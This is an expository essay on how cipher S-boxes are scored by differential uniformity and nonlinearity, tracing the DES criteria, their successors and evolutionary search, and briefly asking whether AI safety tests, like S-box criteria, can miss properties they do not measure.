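# S-boxes chosen by search, the structure their criteria did not measure, and the same question for AI safety tests

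## What an S-box is and how it is scored

An S-box (substitution box) is a fixed table that replaces one small block of bits with another. It is usually the only nonlinear part of a cipher, so much of the cipher's strength depends on the choice of table. Designers have often used a computer search to find one. They list criteria, which are properties a program can measure, and the program uses them to accept, reject or rank candidate tables. Some projects used an evolutionary search, in which the program repeatedly varied its candidates and kept those that scored best. Other designers built their tables from algebra. Since the 1970s, analysts have found regularities in some finished tables that the original criteria did not measure.

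Developers of AI systems also select by score when they test models for safety and filter training data. The structure that remains after such selection is easier to study in ciphers, because an S-box is small enough to examine completely.

### Blocks, rounds and why something must be nonlinear

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-length block of bits. *Block ciphers* (Karpman, 2020) defines it as a family of mappings, one per key, each of which is a permutation of the possible blocks. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs, so anyone with the key can reverse the mapping. Blocks are often 64 or 128 bits long. A full table for 128-bit blocks would have 2^128 rows, too many to write out, so designers build the permutation by repeating a series of small steps that are easy to compute. One pass through the steps is called a round.

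In *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis*, Heys uses a toy cipher with a 16-bit block and four rounds. A round first XORs key bits into the block (the XOR of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise). It then splits the block into four 4-bit pieces, looks each piece up in an S-box with sixteen entries, and moves the 16 resulting bits to new positions in a fixed pattern. The last round skips this rearrangement and ends with one more XOR of key bits. Real ciphers of this type have bigger blocks and more rounds, but the same parts.

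Of these parts, only the S-box is nonlinear. A step is linear when every output bit is the XOR of some fixed selection of input bits. Moving bits around is linear in this sense, and XORing in a key only adds a constant. Suppose a designer left the S-boxes out. However many rounds remained, they would collapse into a single formula,

$$c = Mp \oplus t,$$

where p is the plaintext, c is the ciphertext, M is a matrix of zeros and ones, and t collects everything that the key contributed. The design of a modern cipher is public and only the key is secret, as Kim (2025), in *Analysis and Comparison of Known and Randomly Generated S-boxes for Block Ciphers*, notes, so anyone can compute M. An eavesdropper who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext then gets t by computing c ⊕ Mp, and can read every other block under that key. Extra rounds don't help, because a product of matrices is just another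 matrix. Keeping the matrix itself secret helps only a little. Lester Hill's cipher of 1929 did that with letters in place of bits, and enough matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext turn it into a set of simultaneous linear equations.

So the S-box has to be nonlinear, but a nonlinear S-box can still behave almost linearly or treat some inputs unevenly. Cryptographers measure each of these failings with a table of counts.

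### Differences: the DDT and differential uniformity

Biham and Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker chooses pairs of plaintexts that differ by a fixed XOR and studies how the difference changes through the rounds. XORing both texts with the same key leaves the difference unchanged, since (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′. Linear steps change the difference predictably, so all the uncertainty comes from the S-boxes.

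The difference distribution table, or DDT, records how much uncertainty there is. For an S-box S, an input difference a and an output difference b,

$$\mathrm{DDT}[a,b] = \#\{x : S(x) \oplus S(x \oplus a) = b\}.$$

The differential uniformity is the largest entry for a nonzero input difference:

$$\delta = \max_{a \neq 0,\; b} \mathrm{DDT}[a,b].$$

A lower score is better. Ideally every entry would be 1, but solutions come in pairs, because if x satisfies the condition then so does x ⊕ a. Every entry is therefore even, and the lowest possible score for an S-box with as many output bits as input bits is 2.

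Heys takes a 4-bit S-box from one row of an S-box in DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s. The largest entry in its difference table is 8 out of 16, so one particular input difference leads to one particular output difference half the time. Heys combines this entry with three entries of 6 to find an input difference that leads to a particular difference after three rounds with probability 27/1024, about 2.6 percent. In an ideal 16-bit cipher, the probability would be 1 in 65,536.

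The term "differential uniformity" comes from Nyberg's *Differentially uniform mappings for cryptography* (1993), which supports the measure with a theorem about ciphers built like DES, with at least four rounds and independent random round keys. If the round function has N possible inputs and differential uniformity δ, then the probability of any given nonzero output difference, averaged over the keys, is at most 2(δ/N)². Halving δ therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Few criteria in this field are linked so directly to an attack, which helps explain why designers adopted this one so widely.

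### Linear approximations: the LAT and nonlinearity

Linear cryptanalysis, which Matsui introduced in 1993, looks for XORs of input bits that agree with XORs of output bits more or less often than chance. Here the attacker needs matching plaintexts and ciphertexts but does not have to choose them. Write a·x for the XOR of those bits of x that a mask a selects. For an S-box on n bits, the linear approximation table, or LAT, is

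$$\mathrm{LAT}[a,b] = \#\{x : a\cdot x = b\cdot S(x)\} - 2^{n-1}.$$

An entry of 0 means an even split: the two XORs agree for exactly half the inputs. The nonlinearity is

$$\mathrm{NL} = 2^{n-1} - \max_{a,\; b \neq 0} \left|\mathrm{LAT}[a,b]\right|,$$

which for an 8-bit S-box is 128 minus the largest absolute nontrivial entry. Higher is better. (Many authors, Kim among them, tabulate values exactly twice as large. The nonlinearity comes out the same.)

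The sign of an entry makes no difference to an attacker, because a relation that nearly always fails is as useful as one that nearly always holds. In Heys's borrowed table, the XOR of the last two input bits equals the XOR of the first and last output bits for only 2 of the 16 inputs. The entry is −6, and no nontrivial entry has a larger absolute value, so the nonlinearity is 8 − 6 = 2.

To get from one S-box to a whole cipher, the attacker chains such relations. If the relations are independent and each holds with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is its bias, Matsui's piling-up lemma gives the combined bias as the product of the individual biases times 2^(k−1), where k is the number of relations. Heys chains four relations of bias 1/4 in size across three rounds, which predicts a bias of 1/32, or 0.03125. A simulation with 10,000 plaintexts gave 0.0336. The number of plaintexts needed grows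 roughly as the inverse square of the bias, and here it is about a thousand.

The prediction worked, but it assumes that relations in neighbouring S-boxes are independent, which Heys notes is not strictly correct. Many weak chains with the same start and end can also add up to a strong one. So even for the attack it was made for, an S-box score is a good, measurable proxy for what designers want, which is a cipher that resists attack. Its limits are easier to see on a table small enough to print.

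### A 3-bit table worked in full

Take three input bits x0, x1, x2 and compute each output bit as

$$y_i = x_i \oplus \big(\overline{x_{i+1}} \wedge x_{i+2}\big),$$

counting the indices modulo 3, so that after 2 comes 0 again. In words: flip bit i if the next bit is 0 and the one after that is 1. This is the 3-bit form of the nonlinear step in SHA-3, a standard for hashing data. SHA-3 applies the rule to rows of 5 bits, and the cryptographic permutation Xoodoo applies it to columns of 3. It comes from a formula, with no search involved.

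For the input 100, bit 0 stays 1, because x2 is 0. Bit 1 flips to 1, because x2 is 0 and x0 is 1. Bit 2 stays 0. The output is 110. The other seven entries are worked out the same way. The right-hand column shows each output with bits 0 and 1 swapped.

| Input x0x1x2 | Output y0y1y2 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 010 | 011 | 101 |
| 001 | 101 | 011 |
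| 110 | 100 | 010 |
| 011 | 010 | 100 |
| 101 | 001 | 001 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Now the DDT of the original. For the input difference 100 there are four pairs of inputs. The pair 000 and 100 gives outputs 000 and 110, which differ by 110. The pair 010 and 110 gives 011 and 100, a difference of 111. The pair 001 and 101 gives a difference of 100, and the pair 011 and 111 gives 101. Four pairs, four different output differences. Each pair counts twice, once from each end, so the row contains four entries of 2 and four zeros. Repeating this for every input difference fills the table:

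| Input difference | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

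No entry exceeds 2 except the 8 in the corner, which is there only because equal inputs give equal outputs. The differential uniformity is therefore 2, the best possible.

The LAT is just as uniform. Output bit 0 equals input bit 0 unless x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, so the two agree for 6 of the 8 inputs and the entry is 6 − 4 = +2. Every nonzero output mask gives four entries of +2 or −2 and four zeros. The nonlinearity is 4 − 2 = 2. No invertible 3-bit table can have a higher nonlinearity, because LAT entries are even and their squares add up to 16 in each column, so every column has an entry of at least 2 in absolute value.

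Permutations with differential uniformity 2 are plentiful for odd numbers of bits, but there are none for 4 bits, and mathematicians know of only one for 6 bits, the permutation of Browning, Dillon, McQuistan and Wolfe. Whether any exist for 8 bits or a larger even number is called the "big APN problem", which is still open according to *Testing CCZ-equivalence to permutations via projections of Walsh zero spaces* (2026). For 8-bit permutations, the best known differential uniformity is 4 and the best known nonlinearity is 112. The S-box of AES, the current standard, achieves both.

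### A regularity that both scores miss

The 3-bit table has another property that neither score measures. If you rotate the input one place to the right, moving the last bit to the front, the output rotates the same way. For example, the table maps 100 to 110, so it also maps 010 to 011 and 001 to 101. The entries for 110, 011 and 101 are related in the same way, while 000 and 111 map to themselves. Someone who knows the rule needs only four of the eight entries to work out the rest. Omland and Stănică (2022), in *Affine and cyclic affine equivalence of rotation-symmetric S-boxes*, count 36 invertible 3-bit tables that commute with rotation. There are 40,320 invertible 3-bit tables, so a random one would have the property about once in 1,120 draws.

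The S-box in the swapped column of the table lacks this rotational symmetry. It still sends 100 to 110, so rotating both input and output would require it to send 010 to 011, but it sends 010 to 101. Both scores are unchanged, however. Swapping two output bits swaps the same two bits in every output difference, so the columns of the DDT change places (100 with 010, and 101 with 011) but keep the same numbers. The same happens to the columns of the LAT.

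This is a small example of unmeasured structure, which is a regularity in a component that none of the criteria used to select it measure. A program ranking candidates by differential uniformity and nonlinearity would rank these two tables equally.

As a small correction, the swap disguised the symmetry more than it destroyed it. In the swapped table, rotating the input to the right rotates the output to the *left*. XORing output bit 0 into output bit 1 of the original table hides even that, and still leaves the scores unchanged. Then 100 goes to 100 and 010 goes to 011, and no rotation turns an output with a single 1 into an output with two.

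### Affine equivalence

What the swap and the XOR have in common is that both are affine changes. An affine change multiplies the bits by an invertible matrix and then, optionally, XORs in a constant. Two S-boxes S and S′ are affine equivalent if

$$S' = B \circ S \circ A$$

for some invertible affine changes A of the input and B of the output. In the example A does nothing and B swaps two bits. Such changes relabel the rows and columns of the DDT, and relabel the LAT while possibly flipping signs. The largest entries can't change, so neither can the two scores. Nyberg proved the differential half of this in the paper that defined differential uniformity.

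Bilgin, Nikova and colleagues, in *Threshold Implementations of all 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 S-boxes* (2012), report that equivalence sorts the invertible 3-bit tables into 4 classes and the roughly 2^44 invertible 4-bit tables into 302. There are 1,344 invertible affine changes of 3 bits, so there are 1,344² ways to choose A and B. By Omland and Stănică's count, 168 of those choices leave the example table unchanged, so its class has 1,344²/168 = 10,752 members, more than a quarter of all invertible 3-bit tables. All of them score 2 and 2, but only 12 commute with rotation, so the scores don't determine whether a table has that property.

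If a search uses only the two scores, its scoring doesn't steer it toward those 12 or away from them. Its other settings may, without anyone scoring the result. Picek, Mariot and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving S-boxes Based on Cellular Automata with Genetic Programming*, evolved tables in which a single rule computes every output bit, starting from a different position in the input each time. Every table in that format commutes with rotation. This symmetry came from the format, because their fitness function, the single number that the search tried to improve, contained only an invertibility check, the nonlinearity and the differential uniformity.

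Rotation symmetry by itself isn't a weakness, and it makes a table cheap to build in hardware. But structure that neither score measures can make a cipher easy to break, and Nyberg gave an example in 1993. The example uses S-boxes that treat a block of bits as an element of a finite field, a number system in which division works, and send each element to its inverse or its cube. The inverse map scores very well on both counts, and for odd numbers of bits the cube map has the ideal differential uniformity of 2. Nyberg warned that a DES-like cipher with either map alone as its round function would still be easy to break, because known plaintexts and ciphertexts yield equations of low degree that an attacker can solve for the keys. Nyberg proposed combining the maps with well-chosen affine changes, which are the same kind of operation as the bit swap above and leave both scores unchanged. Two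 designs could therefore have the same scores for their nonlinear part even though only one of them is open to this attack.

Hidden structure can often be recovered if someone looks for it. The 5-bit S-box of Ascon, a lightweight cipher, is by design an affine disguise of the SHA-3 rule. Starting from only the lookup table, Omland and Stănică used patterns in its DDT to cut the number of possible disguised rotations from 10,665,984 to 384, and recovered a rotation-symmetric version. Differential uniformity does not capture these patterns because it records only the DDT's maximum.

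### The same question for AI

AI developers use their own measured scores to decide what to keep. A safety test is an evaluation or classifier used to judge whether an AI system or its output is safe. A training-time filter is a rule or classifier that determines which data or outputs a model is trained on or rewarded for. When developers use such tests and filters to select a system, does it meet the criteria they optimised but fail on properties they did not measure, as some S-boxes have?

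## 1974 to 1995: the DES S-boxes, their secret criteria and their successors

A team at IBM designed DES around 1974, and the US National Bureau of Standards adopted it in 1977. The Bureau published the complete algorithm, including all eight S-boxes, but neither the Bureau nor IBM published the reasons for choosing them. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, gave the first full list of criteria from inside the team in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974, sixteen years before Biham and Shamir presented it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the team kept the criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which works against many other ciphers.

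The secrecy made people suspicious of the S-boxes. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, recounts that early outside analysts found the S-boxes closer to linear functions than they expected random tables to be. A team at Bell Laboratories thought the tables might hide trapdoors. The Lexar report, another early analysis, described some structures that strengthened DES and others that appeared to weaken it, but warned that people readily see structure in random data.

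### The criteria

DES encrypts 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key. It splits the block into two halves of 32 bits, and each round XORs one half with a scrambled copy of the other:

$$m_{i+1} = m_{i-1} \oplus f(k_i, m_i).$$

The scrambling function f contains eight S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four. Together they need 48 input bits, so f uses some of its 32 input bits twice. Each box shares its first two bits with the box before it and its last two with the box after it, while the middle two go to that box alone. After the lookup, a fixed permutation spreads the 32 output bits over the boxes of the next round.

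The first criterion, S-1, set the size of the tables at six bits in and four out, the largest that would let all of DES fit on one chip in 1974. The others were these:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| S-2 | No single output bit is close to a linear function of the input bits. |
| S-3 | With the first and last input bits fixed, the 16 settings of the other four give each possible output exactly once. |
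| S-4 | Changing one input bit changes at least two output bits. |
| S-5 | Changing the two middle input bits and nothing else changes at least two output bits. |
| S-6 | Changing the first two input bits and leaving the last two alone always changes the output, whatever happens to the middle two. |
| S-7 | For any nonzero input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs give the same output difference. |
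| S-8 | The tables and their order make it as unlikely as possible that three neighbouring boxes with changed inputs all give unchanged outputs. |

S-2 keeps the cipher from being close to linear. S-3 to S-8 help against differential cryptanalysis, but only S-7 limits the differential uniformity. It allows at most eight pairs with the same input and output differences, which gives a limit of 16 because the difference table counts each pair twice. The other five concern particular bit positions and matter because the boxes' inputs overlap.

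An attacker using differences wants a pattern that involves as few S-boxes as possible. A box is active if its input differs between the two texts. Under S-7, each active box multiplies the probability of the pattern by at most 1/4. The most probable patterns include rounds with no active boxes. To get such a round every second round, the attacker needs two different inputs to f that produce the same output. Knudsen (1993), in *Iterative Characteristics of DES and s2-DES*, gives a short proof that this takes at least three neighbouring active boxes.

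If only one box is active, the bits it shares with its neighbours have not changed, so the change is in its middle two bits, and its output changes by S-4 or S-5. If two neighbouring boxes are active, the argument depends on the two bits they share. If neither shared bit changed, each box has changes only in its middle two bits, so its output changes as before. If exactly one changed, one of the boxes has a changed input with the same first and last bits, and its output changes by S-3. If both changed, the second box has an input difference that starts with 11 and ends with 00, and its output changes by S-6.

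That leaves three active boxes in every second round. S-7 alone would allow such a pattern a probability of up to (1/4)³ = 1/64 per two rounds. The IBM team wrote S-8 for this case and brought the best value down to

$$\frac{7}{32}\cdot\frac{4}{32}\cdot\frac{5}{32} = \frac{35}{8192} \approx \frac{1}{234}.$$

An attack on the full cipher has to get through this step six times, so S-8 may have raised the attacker's cost by a factor of up to (234/64)⁶, or about 2,400. (The figure of 1/234 is an average. Knudsen notes that for any given key the probability is either 1/146 or 1/585, depending on two key bits.)

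The defence worked well. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, but their attack was faster than exhaustive key search only up to 15 rounds. Their improved attack of December 1991 covered all 16 rounds but needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts, which are texts that the attacker picks and gets encrypted under the secret key. Coppersmith put this at more than 10^15 bytes and considered the attack infeasible.

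Changing the DES S-boxes nearly always made the cipher weaker against differential attack. According to Schneier's summary of the known results, the attack needs 2^47 chosen plaintexts against the original tables but only 2^18 to 2^20 against random ones. Changing a single entry can reduce the number to 2^33, and reordering the same eight tables can reduce it to 2^38. The best reordering raises it only to 2^48, according to lecture slides by the Korean cryptographer Kwangjo Kim. Reordering does not change any table's differential uniformity or nonlinearity, so a designer could not have identified the bad orders from those two scores.

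### How IBM generated the tables

A designer can use the criteria to reject tables, but they don't explain how to find good ones, and there is little evidence of how IBM did so. The most specific account is second-hand. *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, a mailing-list post by Hughes (2004), reports an interview with Walt Tuchman, who had worked on DES at IBM. Tuchman said that the team set mathematical requirements and ran a program over a weekend on an IBM 360/195, a large computer, to print candidates that met them. The chip designers then picked the candidates that would make the smallest chip. If this is right, the DES S-boxes came from a search with pass-or-fail criteria, rather than from an evolutionary method or an algebraic construction, and the final choice was based on circuit size, which is unrelated to resistance to attack.

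In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay call the origin of the tables a mystery and mention a legend that IBM outsourced their design to the NSA. Tuchman told Hughes that the NSA had no hand in selecting the final S-boxes once the requirements were set. In late 1977, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began a classified study of the agency's role. According to Schneier, the unclassified summary cleared the NSA of improper involvement but said that the agency had indirectly helped develop the S-box structures. Tuchman's account and the summary could both be true if the NSA influenced the requirements and left the search to IBM. The committee did not publish the details that might settle the question.

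A weekend's computing seems plausible. De Meyer and Vaudenay wrote a program that produces tables meeting a somewhat stricter version of the IBM list. By S-3, a DES S-box consists of four rows, each a permutation of 16 values. The program finds every suitable 4-bit row and then fits compatible rows together, which takes about a minute on a laptop and less than 17 megabytes of memory. They estimate that about 2^33 tables, more than nine billion, satisfy their list. The IBM criteria were demanding but still left an enormous choice of tables, and any property not on the list could vary freely among them.

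### What S-2 left out

One such property was the behaviour of several output bits taken together. An S-box with four output bits has 15 different XORs of one or more of them. S-2 covers only the four that consist of a single bit. Coppersmith's paper includes a stronger version, S-2′, which covers all 15, but as far as Coppersmith could recall, the team had not used it.

By then the omission had turned out to matter. In *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (1994, first presented in 1993), Matsui computed the linear approximation tables of the DES S-boxes and found the strongest relation in the fifth box. Its second input bit from the left equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with 32 for an even split, so the table entry is −20.

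De Meyer and Vaudenay measured each DES table both ways. Converted to the same scale, their results are:

| DES S-box | Largest entry for a single output bit | Largest entry for any XOR of output bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 7 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 12 | 16 |

In seven of the eight tables, the strongest relation uses more than one output bit. Some of this gap would appear even in random tables, because there are more combinations of output bits than single bits. But the other IBM criteria seem to have made the problem worse. De Meyer and Vaudenay listed all the 4-bit rows that meet the parts of S-3, S-4 and S-5 that apply to a single row, and found 60,834,432. In about 95 percent of them, some XOR of output bits is exactly a linear function of the input bits, or the complement of one. None of the rest has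 a nonlinearity above 2, while the best 4-bit permutations reach 4.

A likely reason is S-4, which requires at least two output bits to change when one input bit changes. If exactly two change, the XOR of all four output bits stays the same. That XOR therefore tends to depend on the input in a fairly simple way, and Matsui's strongest relation uses it. So a rule written to resist differential attacks probably helped to create a linear weakness that S-2 did not measure. The early analysts who thought the tables too close to linear were partly right, although nothing here suggests that anyone introduced the weakness on purpose.

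To attack the cipher, Matsui chained relations of this kind across rounds. For a three-round version of DES, using the relation in the first and third rounds gives an equation that holds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{64}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{52}{64}\right)^2 \approx 0.70,$$

a bias of about 0.20. Had the largest entry been 14, as it is for the single output bits of the same table, the bias would have been about 0.10. The attacker would have needed roughly four times as much data, and the penalty grows with every further use of the relation.

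Matsui estimated that his attack on all 16 rounds would need about 2^47 known plaintexts. The differential attack also needed about 2^47 plaintexts, but they had to be chosen plaintexts, which are harder to obtain. Matsui soon reduced the number of known plaintexts to about 2^43 and, according to Kwangjo Kim's slides, carried out the attack on twelve workstations in 50 days.

Coppersmith responded that collecting that much text from a machine that holds the secret key would still be a huge undertaking, and that S-2, though incomplete, had helped DES resist the attack. But S-2′ would have given more protection, and he recommended that future designers take it into account.

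### s2DES and the strict avalanche criterion

Other designers had already begun to replace the tables. In 1991, after the first differential attacks were published but before Matsui's attack, Kwangjo Kim presented s2DES, which changes only the eight S-boxes of DES. Kim built each table one output bit at a time from functions that satisfy the strict avalanche criterion, without evolutionary search.

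Webster and Tavares had introduced that criterion to combine two older ideas: every output bit should depend on every input bit, and changing one input bit should change half the output bits on average. In the definition given by Lloyd, in *Counting Functions Satisfying a Higher Order Strict Avalanche Criterion*, each output bit changes with probability one half whenever a single input bit changes. For a table with six input bits this means

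$$\#\{x : S_j(x) \neq S_j(x \oplus e_i)\} = 32$$

for every input position i and output position j, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

The strict avalanche criterion resembles S-4, but S-4 is a guarantee about every input and the avalanche criterion is an average. A DES-style table that satisfies S-3 cannot satisfy both. Under the avalanche criterion, flipping one input bit changes each of the four output bits half the time, so two of them change on average. S-4 requires at least two to change every time, so a table can satisfy both only if exactly two change every time. But then flipping one input bit never changes the XOR of the four output bits, so the XOR is the same for every input. S-3 rules that out because it requires each row to contain all 16 outputs. Kim kept S-3 and the avalanche criterion, and so had to drop S-4.

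Knudsen found that s2DES had lost S-5 and S-6 as well, which this argument doesn't explain. De Meyer and Vaudenay give an example of the loss of S-4. In the first s2DES table, the inputs 001000 and 001001 give the outputs 1011 and 1001, so changing one input bit changes only one output bit.

The loss of S-6 did the most damage. In DES, S-6 is what stops two neighbouring active boxes from cancelling when both shared bits change. In s2DES they can cancel, and Knudsen found a two-round pattern with only two active boxes and a probability of

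$$\frac{8}{64}\cdot\frac{10}{64} \approx \frac{1}{51}.$$

The best such pattern in DES has probability 1/234. Knudsen estimated that an attack on all 16 rounds of s2DES would need about 2^35 chosen plaintexts, about 4,000 times fewer than for DES, but did not work out the attack in detail. The loss of S-4 also allowed six-round patterns that average only one active box per round. Over the same number of rounds, these were more likely than the best pattern in DES but less likely than the one above.

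One of Kim's five criteria was "Resistance against differential attacks", so the designer had considered the right attack, but tables that passed Kim's tests could still make DES easier to attack. De Meyer and Vaudenay judge that the individual s2DES tables have good differential and linear properties. The weakness appears only when the tables are used in DES, where neighbouring boxes share input bits.

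### s3DES, s4DES and s5DES

Kim's group next proposed s3DES. Schneier reports that analysts found it weaker than DES against linear cryptanalysis. Biham suggested a small change to make it secure against both linear and differential cryptanalysis. The resulting version, which Schneier prints, swaps the first two S-boxes. Like the reordering of the DES tables, this changes how the boxes work together but not their entries.

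The group then developed better search techniques and proposed s4DES and s5DES. A patent from this period by Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Apparatus and method for generating a secure substitution-box immune to cryptanalyses*, shows how they worked. A program generates random rows, combines four into a table, and keeps the table if it passes a series of checks. The search is again pass-or-fail, with no evolution. One check extends S-6 to more input differences. Another limits entries in the linear approximation table to 16 for all XORs of output bits, the kind of test S-2′ describes. Later checks require particular entries to be zero in particular boxes, to stop linear relations from chaining from one round to the next. The inventors claimed that neither differential nor linear cryptanalysis would apply to DES with the new tables.

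The new approach worked against linear cryptanalysis. *Feistel Schemes and Bi-Linear Cryptanalysis* (Courtois, 2005) describes s5DES as substantially stronger than DES in this respect. s5DES also regained the properties whose loss had weakened s2DES. But according to De Meyer and Vaudenay, it violates criterion S-7, because in its first S-box 9 of the 32 pairs with a certain input difference give the same output difference, and IBM's limit was 8. This is a small excess in one entry, and by itself it is not evidence that a differential attack on s5DES would take less work than one on DES.

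Courtois, Castagnos and Goubin (2003), in *What do DES S-boxes Say to Each Other?*, found that the s5DES tables share an unexpected structure, and thought that it substantially reduced the credibility of s5DES as a replacement for DES. The structure helps with bi-linear relations, which combine XORs with products of a bit from one half of the block and a bit from the other. Courtois later found several such relations in s5DES with stronger biases than any known for DES. So s5DES improved on DES for the linear relations its designers measured but did worse on the closely related bi-linear ones, which they had not measured.

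How much this matters for the full cipher is less clear. In *New Combined Attacks on Block Ciphers*, Biham, Dunkelman and Keller (2005) combined differences with bi-linear relations to attack an eight-round version of s5DES with only 384 chosen plaintexts. Eight-round DES had already been broken in minutes in 1990, so such an attack is little evidence about the full sixteen rounds. Courtois and colleagues had also reported odd relations between the tables of DES itself, but they revised those claims when the relations turned out to be much less exceptional than they had looked, so the Lexar warning about seeing structure in random data still applied.

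### How far the pattern goes

The replacements had different weaknesses. s2DES was weaker than DES against differential cryptanalysis, s3DES was weaker against linear cryptanalysis, and s5DES has larger bi-linear biases. From s3DES onward, the designers were repairing faults that analysts had found in earlier tables, and each repair worked better against its intended fault than against related ones. One group designed all four replacements, so this is closer to one case history than to four independent trials.

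No table could satisfy both S-4 and the strict avalanche criterion, but S-2′ could be added without giving up the IBM criteria. The tables that De Meyer and Vaudenay generated satisfy those criteria and also keep every linear entry within a limit of 14, which only one of the eight DES tables does. By their calculation, the best linear pattern over 16 rounds falls from about 2^−45 to 2^−51, and the best differential pattern falls from about 2^−62 to 2^−69. These figures cover only the two attacks they selected the tables to resist. They report no test with bi-linear relations, which would give better evidence of whether their list of criteria also left something out.

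The criteria IBM wrote in 1974 protected DES very well against differential cryptanalysis, the attack they were meant to resist. When outsiders rediscovered the attack, they needed an impractical amount of chosen plaintext to use it on DES, and most changes to the S-boxes made the attack easier. *A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES* reported that, despite Matsui's attack, trying every key was still the most realistic way to break the cipher about 25 years after its development. DES went out of use mainly because its 56-bit key was too short, which no choice of S-boxes could have changed.

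## Evolutionary search for S-boxes, 1990s to 2026

IBM's program and those of Kwangjo Kim's group generated candidate tables and discarded any that failed a check, however narrowly. From the late 1990s, researchers tried searches that start with a mediocre table and improve it by small changes. Millan and colleagues made the first major attempt in 1999 with a genetic algorithm, according to *Using evolutionary computation to create vectorial Boolean functions with low differential uniformity* (McLaughlin and Clark, 2013). A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and combines pairs of them into new ones. Most later work has concerned invertible 8-bit tables, the kind that AES uses.

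### The procedure

Researchers usually write a candidate as a list of its outputs in order of input. For an invertible 8-bit table, the list contains each number from 0 to 255 exactly once, so it is a permutation. The 3-bit table taken from SHA-3 becomes 0, 5, 3, 2, 6, 1, 4, 7. Swapping two entries always gives another invertible table, so the program never spends time on tables that cannot be inverted for decryption. Researchers have also tried treating the output bits as separate functions, but Jakobovic, Martins and colleagues (2019), in *A characterisation of S-box fitness landscapes in cryptography*, note that this has not worked well for invertible tables larger than 4 bits.

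Kuznetsov, Poluyanenko and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Approach to S-box Generation*, describe a simple version of the search:

1. Shuffle the numbers 0 to 255 to make each starting table.
2. Make several copies of every table in the population, and swap two randomly chosen entries in each copy.
3. Score the copies. If one has a nonlinearity of at least 104, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise rank all the tables, first by nonlinearity and then by a fitness function, and keep the best.
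5. Go back to step 2, and give up after 150,000 rounds.

They tried populations of 1 to 21 tables and 1 to 31 copies of each, with 100 runs for each of 121 settings. A population of one did best for every number of copies. With 21 tables and 31 copies, a run had to score 192,493 tables on average, about four times as many as at the best setting. They call the method a genetic algorithm, but it never combines two parents and relies only on random changes and selection. They acknowledge that with a population of one it closely resembles hill climbing, in which a program takes improving steps until it finds no more.

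Other searches differ mainly in how they treat changes for the worse. Clark, Jacob and Stepney, in *The Design of S-Boxes by Simulated Annealing*, used a method that keeps one candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. If a swap raises the cost by Δ, the program accepts it with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Early on, the search wanders widely, and by the end it accepts almost nothing but improvements. McLaughlin and Clark also tried combining pairs of tables, which takes some care, because splicing two permutations usually repeats some numbers and loses others. For 5-bit tables, this did less well than annealing. They suggest one difficulty with such methods: affine equivalence gives very different-looking lists the same scores, so two good parents may have little in common that is worth combining.

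### Why the fitness function adds up the whole table

Nonlinearity, the obvious fitness function for finding highly nonlinear S-boxes, works badly because it depends only on the largest entries in the LAT.

Suppose the program swaps the outputs for inputs i and j. The entry LAT[a,b] changes only if the mask a gives different bits for i and j, and the mask b gives different bits for their outputs. Half of the input masks and half of the output masks do this, so a quarter of the entries change, each by exactly 2 up or down. A particular entry therefore shrinks in about one swap in eight. But the nonlinearity rises only if every entry tied for largest shrinks at once and no entry just below them grows to the old maximum.

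If k entries tie for largest, the chance that a swap raises the nonlinearity is at best around 1 in 8^k, assuming the entries behave roughly independently. An 8-bit table allows 32,640 different swaps, which is almost 8^5. With more than about five tied entries, there is probably no single swap that raises the nonlinearity, and a program that scores only nonlinearity has no way to choose between its options. *A Systematic Study on the Design of Odd-Sized Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions* (2025) makes the same point about functions with a single output bit, where a search may have to change several parts of a candidate together before the score changes.

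Clark and colleagues' remedy was to add up the whole table. Doubling every LAT entry gives the Walsh–Hadamard spectrum, the scaling that most of these papers use, and the cost is

$$\mathrm{WHS} = \sum_{b=1}^{255}\sum_{a=0}^{255}\Big|\,\big|2\,\mathrm{LAT}[a,b]\big| - X\,\Big|^{R}.$$

A lower cost is better. The researcher picks X and R. Kuznetsov and colleagues use X = 0 and R = 12, so an LAT entry of 24 adds 2.8 times as much to the cost as an entry of 22, and 4,096 times as much as an entry of 12. The largest entries still dominate the cost, but shrinking any one of them lowers it.

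A remedy that takes less computation keeps nonlinearity as the main score and breaks ties by counting how many entries share the largest value. The 2025 study does this, and so does *NegaBent, No Regrets* (2026), which also evolves functions with a single output bit.

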